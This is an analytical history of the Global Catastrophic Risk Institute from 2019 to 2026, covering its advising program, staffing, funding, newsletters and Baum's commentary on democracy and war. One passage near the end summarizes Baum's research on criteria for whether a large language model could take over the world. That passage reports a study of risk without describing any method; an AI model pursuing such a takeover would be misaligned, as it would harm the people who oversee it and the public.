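In 2021, GCRI asked people who wanted to join to send a short email describing their background, what they hoped to gain and where they lived, and to include a résumé or a link to a professional website. They could also suggest how they might contribute to a GCRI project. GCRI usually followed up with a phone or video call to give advice on careers or research. It then introduced some of the callers to each other or to people in its wider network. A few went on to work with GCRI on topics ranging from AI policy to forecasting.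 In GCRI's *June Newsletter* (2022), Baum told readers that they could stop after one call or stay for a longer project.

The program's main expense in 2019 was $150 for an internet phone service, which GCRI used for 40 individual sessions and several group calls.

| Year | People who got in touch | People GCRI spoke with | Individual calls | Introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 50 | Not given | 40 | 27 |
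| 2020 | Not given | 50 | Not given | Not given |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 99 | 44 |
| 2022 | 73 | 54 | Not given | 22 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 44 | 54 |
| 2024 | Not given | 23 | Not given | 16 |

GCRI's advising and collaboration program was largest in 2021, when 96 people wrote from at least 24 countries. Of these, 39 were interested in the AI policy project and 21 in one on relations between China and the United States, according to GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021). GCRI hoped for a bigger round in 2022, but interest fell. In 2023, about half of the participants wanted to work on AI governance, GCRI reported. It made more introductions that year than in any other, although it spoke with about half as many people as in 2021.

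GCRI wrote that it spoke with more than twice as many people in 2021 as in any earlier year. That would put every earlier round at 40 people or fewer, but it gave a figure of 50 in its 2020 report. GCRI may have counted conversations differently from year to year.

A larger gap is that the figures measure activity, not results. GCRI did not report how many people later found work in the field, how many introductions proved useful, or what participants would have done without its help. People who answer such a call are already motivated, so some would have entered the field anyway. Six participants from 2021 gave testimonials, and one said Baum had found the right people to answer questions that he could not. GCRI published these accounts to present its own program, so they illustrate how it can help but don't show how often it does.

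The evidence from the joint projects is firmer. Four people from the 2021 round were due to present research with GCRI at that year's Society for Risk Analysis meeting, which none of them had attended before.

GCRI created its Fellowship Program in 2021 to recognize its best outside collaborators. It named twelve Fellows that year, including eight from the 2021 advising round and two from earlier rounds. Baum took these numbers as a sign of the advising program's value. They are limited evidence of that, because GCRI chose the Fellows from its own collaborators and the advising program was the main way to become one, but they do show that emailing GCRI could lead to substantial joint work.

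The four Fellows GCRI named in 2022 had worked on nuclear war, public health and scenarios for artificial general intelligence. GCRI called the 2024 group its third, which implies that it named none in 2023. The three 2024 Fellows worked on peace in East Asia, on undergraduate education and ties with insurers, and on building the field in Africa.

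## A smaller staff, a new website and GCRI's standing, 2023–2026

GCRI meant to spend 2023 taking part in public debate, but it lost half of its core team around the start of the year. Andrea Owe left at the end of 2022, and McKenna Fitzgerald, the deputy director, left in January. Baum (2023) told subscribers of Fitzgerald's departure seven months later, in *August 2023 Newsletter*. Only the two founders remained on the core team, and one of them, Barrett, also had posts elsewhere.

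### A quiet year

GCRI's plan for 2023 responded to the events of 2022, including the war in Ukraine, a summer of extreme weather and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of the field. GCRI thought that outreach might replace research as its main work, and it expected a more public role to bring online harassment. As a trial run, Baum had posted Twitter threads on the war in the autumn of 2022, drawing on GCRI's model of the probability of nuclear war.

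In its *2023 Annual Report*, GCRI called 2023 "a year of learning and transition" and said it had used the relatively quiet year to rethink its direction. According to a summary of the report on the website Live Forever Club, GCRI's aim for the year was to join public conversations about catastrophic risk more actively, in a constructive and sustainable way. The summary lists two research papers, contacts with policymakers, commentary articles and talks.

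One of the papers set out an "all-hazards" approach to policy, meaning measures that address several catastrophic risks at once. In the other, Baum and Andreas Vilhelmsson of Lund University argued that the field of public health could do a great deal to understand and limit the harm from nuclear winter, but had done little.

The commentary was more local than the plan had suggested. In August, Baum told subscribers about two articles he had written on the New York area, where he lives. He argued in *City Limits* that the city's housing plans had to deal with climate change as well as affordability, and in the *Jersey Journal* that widening a turnpike extension would harm the environment even if everyone drove electric cars. Both articles concern a global risk, but neither offers what GCRI had said the public most needed, an explanation of a major world event.

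GCRI also issued two formal statements in January 2023. One responded to comments on race and intelligence by Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* the newsletter had summarized in 2014. GCRI called the idea of a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence harmful and scientifically dubious. The other addressed the makeup of GCRI's own team, which after the two departures consisted entirely of white men from very similar backgrounds. GCRI wrote that it was "not happy about it."

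Later in 2023, GCRI named three Fellows, two of them from new catastrophic risk organizations in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world. GCRI miscounted when it described the 2024 Fellows as its third group, which would imply that it had named none in 2023.

### One person left

Barrett left the core team in late 2024 to become a senior technical advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. GCRI said the job prevented him from continuing as director of research but allowed him to stay on as a senior advisor. The department had paid for four GCRI projects between 2013 and 2016, worth $185,000 in total, and Barrett worked on all four, according to Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

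Baum was now the only member of the core team. In his letter for the 2024 report, he wrote that he and his colleagues had considered many options, including closing GCRI. He said GCRI was small partly because the field was more interested in work on single risks than in GCRI's cross-risk agenda, but also that "there was still a lot that we could have done differently." He took full responsibility, but did not say which decisions he regretted.

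GCRI's funding gives some support to the first cause. The major grants that Baum lists from 2017 onward total $1.45 million, about two thirds of it for work on AI. All of the AI money came from one donor, Gordon Irlam, so it reflects his preference more clearly than the field's. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, listed research on "cross-cutting efforts" among the things a donor could support, but said it did not have a strong understanding of how more money in this area would reduce the risks. Such doubts could make a funder hesitate to pay for cross-risk work even if it likes the idea.

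There is also evidence for the second cause. By the end of 2022, GCRI had stopped seeking money to expand its team, and the next two departures shrank it further. The latest grants on Baum's list are $200,000 from Irlam in 2022 and $53,000 from Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in 2024. The list leaves out smaller sums, and Irlam also supported the advising program in 2023, but $53,000 is far below the $350,000 a year that GCRI was spending in 2022.

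Baum decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent institute doing cross-risk work, much as GCRI had argued since its founding. He wrote in the letter that he had spent much of 2024 trying to make GCRI more successful as an organization, which included "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago." He expected the results to become visible in 2025 but did not promise that the changes would work.

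GCRI still reported five publications for 2024. The largest was *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey produced with the research firm Nemesys Insights. It anonymously asked 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists around the world whether the virus came from wild animals or from scientific research. Public argument over the question had relied on whichever experts chose to speak up. The other four were journal papers. In one, Baum argued that earlier studies had defined global catastrophic risk too narrowly, and that climate change qualifies because its worst effects are so uncertain.

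### The last newsletters

GCRI's old blog has ten newsletters from after June 2021.

| Year | Issues | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, from July | 4 | August, September, November, December |
| 2022 | 5 | February, March, June, November, December |
| 2023 | 1 | August |

The first two letters introduced new papers, on collective action and on how to govern AI companies. In February 2022 Baum wrote that the invasion of Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war between Russia and the United States or NATO. In March he added that the war also mattered for climate change, pandemics and AI. In most of the other letters, GCRI thanked supporters, reviewed the year or asked for advisees or donations.

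De Neufville posted the issues through GCRI's *November Newsletter* (2021), a month before he left. Fitzgerald posted the next one and the June 2022 issue. After she left, only one more issue appeared, GCRI's *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023), which Baum posted. The newsletter had revived in 2016, when GCRI hired de Neufville to run it, and it faded when nobody on the staff had that job.

GCRI added at least fifteen more posts to the old blog after that issue, including one on Barrett's move, but none is a newsletter. GCRI may have kept sending newsletters by email without reprinting them, but it had reprinted them since 2012, so the newsletter more likely lapsed.

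The blog was also coming to an end. GCRI announced a new website at gcri.org and said that the old one, gcrinstitute.org, would probably go offline soon. The notice is undated, but it came after the 2024 report, and Baum's May 2025 CV already gives the new address. Baum's personal website lists his research and commentary for 2025 and 2026 without mentioning a newsletter or an annual report, but either could exist without appearing in such a list.

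### Democracy, AI and war

American politics prompted the work on that list. Baum (2026) wrote that the 2024 election and the Trump administration had made him fear for American democracy and for the country's ability to avoid catastrophe. He responded by reading political science, and GCRI published what he wrote as a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk.

| Date | Subject of the article |
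|---|---|
| April 2025 | The decline of public participation, and Baum's own part in it |
| October 2025 | How governments make decisions |
| January 2026 | Americans who consider the status quo already catastrophic |
| February 2026 | The New Deal, neoliberalism and what should follow them |
| May 2026 | Political corruption |
| June 2026 | The record of policy campaigns with and without citizens |
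| July 2026 | How citizens organize to gain political power |

Baum concluded that many of the problems predated the Trump administration. He traced them to around the 1970s, when in his view American political culture became more individualistic and more tolerant of inequality and corruption, while people took less part in civic life and lost faith in government solutions. In the February article he proposed replacing neoliberalism with what he called "democratic welfarism." The subject is relevant to catastrophic risk because a government that cannot act on ordinary problems is unlikely to act on catastrophic ones.

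His writing on AI stayed closer to GCRI's earlier work. In a paper published online in July 2024, he set out seven criteria for judging whether a large language model could take over the world, and found that the models of the time met none of them. He recommended checking future models against the same criteria. In April 2025 he described sharply divided expert opinion and leaned toward the skeptics, citing the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics," or large collections of separate rules of thumb. A year later he saw mixed progress and proposed a strategy that allowed for the difficult politics of the United States. In July 2026 he wrote about recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the government's response to them.

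That month Baum still thought an imminent AI takeover was unlikely, though with "some worrying uncertainty." His 2026 view may be right, but the 2024 paper, the only full risk analysis of language models on his list, is weak evidence for it because the models it assessed are now several generations old.

With its war commentaries, GCRI did what it had hoped to do in 2023. In February 2026 Baum wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine might seem low but that there were signs this could change. In March he wrote about the Iran war as a case of very bad high-stakes decision-making, with consequences for nuclear proliferation, AI and climate change. The same month GCRI published a symposium on world peace, in which experts discussed whether peace was worth pursuing and what could be done in practice to promote it. Baum argued that the subject mattered because better relations between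 rival countries would make several global problems easier to solve.

In August 2026, Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security published a longer report on militaries. It covers how armed forces affect catastrophic risk, most obviously by fighting wars, but also through research and development, environmental damage, activities in space and their role in managing disasters.

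This is a steady output for an institute with one core member, and Baum still found people to work with on the symposium and the report. The work had shifted towards commentary since 2024, when four of GCRI's five publications were journal papers. Baum's recent list has more than ten commentary articles and one new journal paper from 2026, on the ethics of altering outer space. Commentary can keep up with events, but outside reviewers don't usually check it as they do journal papers.

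### Experts and citizens

Baum's reading also led him to criticize his own profession. In July 2026 he wrote that risk and policy experts usually give politically neutral advice straight to government officials. He objected that this approach "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves nobody with the power to resist when officials go wrong, though he did not dispute the value of the advice. He wanted experts to help organize citizens instead, so that they could elect better politicians, press them to vote for better policies and help carry those policies out.

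Baum gave three examples of public activism whose effects he considered good. In the 1980s, Americans campaigned for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union, and he believed their campaign helped end the Cold War and may even have prevented a nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate advocates failed with a strategy aimed at insiders, then succeeded after they involved the grassroots. In 2026, opposition to data centers was changing policy and hurting the business of AI companies. He considered public opposition to nuclear power harmful and blamed it on mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources.

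The climate example is the most useful of these because it compares two strategies for the same cause. However, much else changed between the two attempts, including the price of clean energy. The Cold War example is harder to assess because the Soviet Union had its own strong reasons to seek an agreement. Nuclear power is a problem for the argument because the citizens organized and won but, by Baum's own account, were wrong. He accepted that results depend on what citizens fight for, and said that technical expertise could inform their choice.

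Experts have good reason to advise officials directly. Much policy consists of details that few citizens have time to follow. In March 2022, for example, GCRI answered a request from the White House science office for comments on the national plan for AI research. A mass movement was unlikely to form around that plan, and other interested parties would have had more influence on it if experts had not commented. Advice can also work faster than a movement, which takes years to build. And officials of either party can listen more easily to a neutral analyst than to someone who is organizing voters against them. Barrett moved further into this kind of work in 2024 by joining the government.

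The two approaches conflict only if expert advice to officials displaces citizens. Advising may just take up time that experts could have spent on civic groups, and then the question is how to divide that time. Baum's examples mostly show what citizens achieved and give little evidence of whether expert advice had held them back.

If GCRI followed Baum's argument, it would have to change its outreach considerably. Its earlier work with congressional staff and standards bodies was the kind of insider advice he now criticized, and its newsletter mainly addressed people already interested in the field. In 2017 Baum had defended GCRI as a think tank rather than a campaign. It could remain a think tank and supply research to unions, churches or local groups, but he has not named any such partner. GCRI has operated as a project of a tax-exempt charity, which under American law can inform voters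 but cannot campaign for or against candidates.

### How others see GCRI

Outsiders have paid attention to GCRI's research, and to Baum in particular, since the institute's early years. When GiveWell looked for people who thought broadly about all the catastrophic risks, it published notes from conversations with two of them, Baum and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute. The field was small then, so this is weaker evidence of Baum's standing today.

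Academic journals have given Baum more lasting recognition. He has been an associate editor of *AI & Society* since 2016 and of *Science and Engineering Ethics* since 2019. By May 2025 he had reviewed submissions to the journal *Futures* 32 times. A paper on the long-term future of civilization, which he wrote with 13 others, won an outstanding paper award from the journal *Foresight* in 2020. These facts come from Baum's CV.

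Public bodies have also invited him to speak. In December 2021 he spoke at a US National Academies workshop on anticipating rare events, and the published proceedings include his remarks. In July 2022 he spoke about the global effects of asteroid impacts at a meeting hosted by NASA's planetary defense office. These invitations show that the hosts took him seriously, but not that they acted on what he said.

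Baum's closest tie among GCRI's peers is to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, where he has been a research affiliate since 2017 and an advisory board member since 2023. CSER's reading and listening list, *Understanding Risk and Resilience*, includes a BBC podcast on whether humans will survive the century, on which Baum was one of six guests. The listing is a mild endorsement, but not a fully independent one, because Baum and other guests already had posts at the center.

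GCRI has appeared in the general press only occasionally. Project Syndicate's author page for Baum lists a single column, on AI, from May 2018. GCRI told its subscribers that *Vox* had quoted his 2022 BBC Future article on how to evaluate the risk of nuclear war. Baum also gave an interview to the podcast *AI and You*, which introduced GCRI as having tackled "the biggest of big problems since 2011." Producers and editors evidently turn to him when they need someone who can discuss several kinds of catastrophe.

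Nearly all of this attention went to Baum's papers, articles and talks, and none of it shows that many people read the newsletter. GCRI gave no subscriber numbers in its annual reports for 2022 and 2024 or in its last newsletter. The closest measure is the response to its open calls, which drew fewer than a hundred inquiries even in the best year. GCRI also posted those calls on its website, so some of the people who wrote in may never have subscribed, and most subscribers had no reason to reply. The response is equally consistent with a list of a few hundred names or several thousand.
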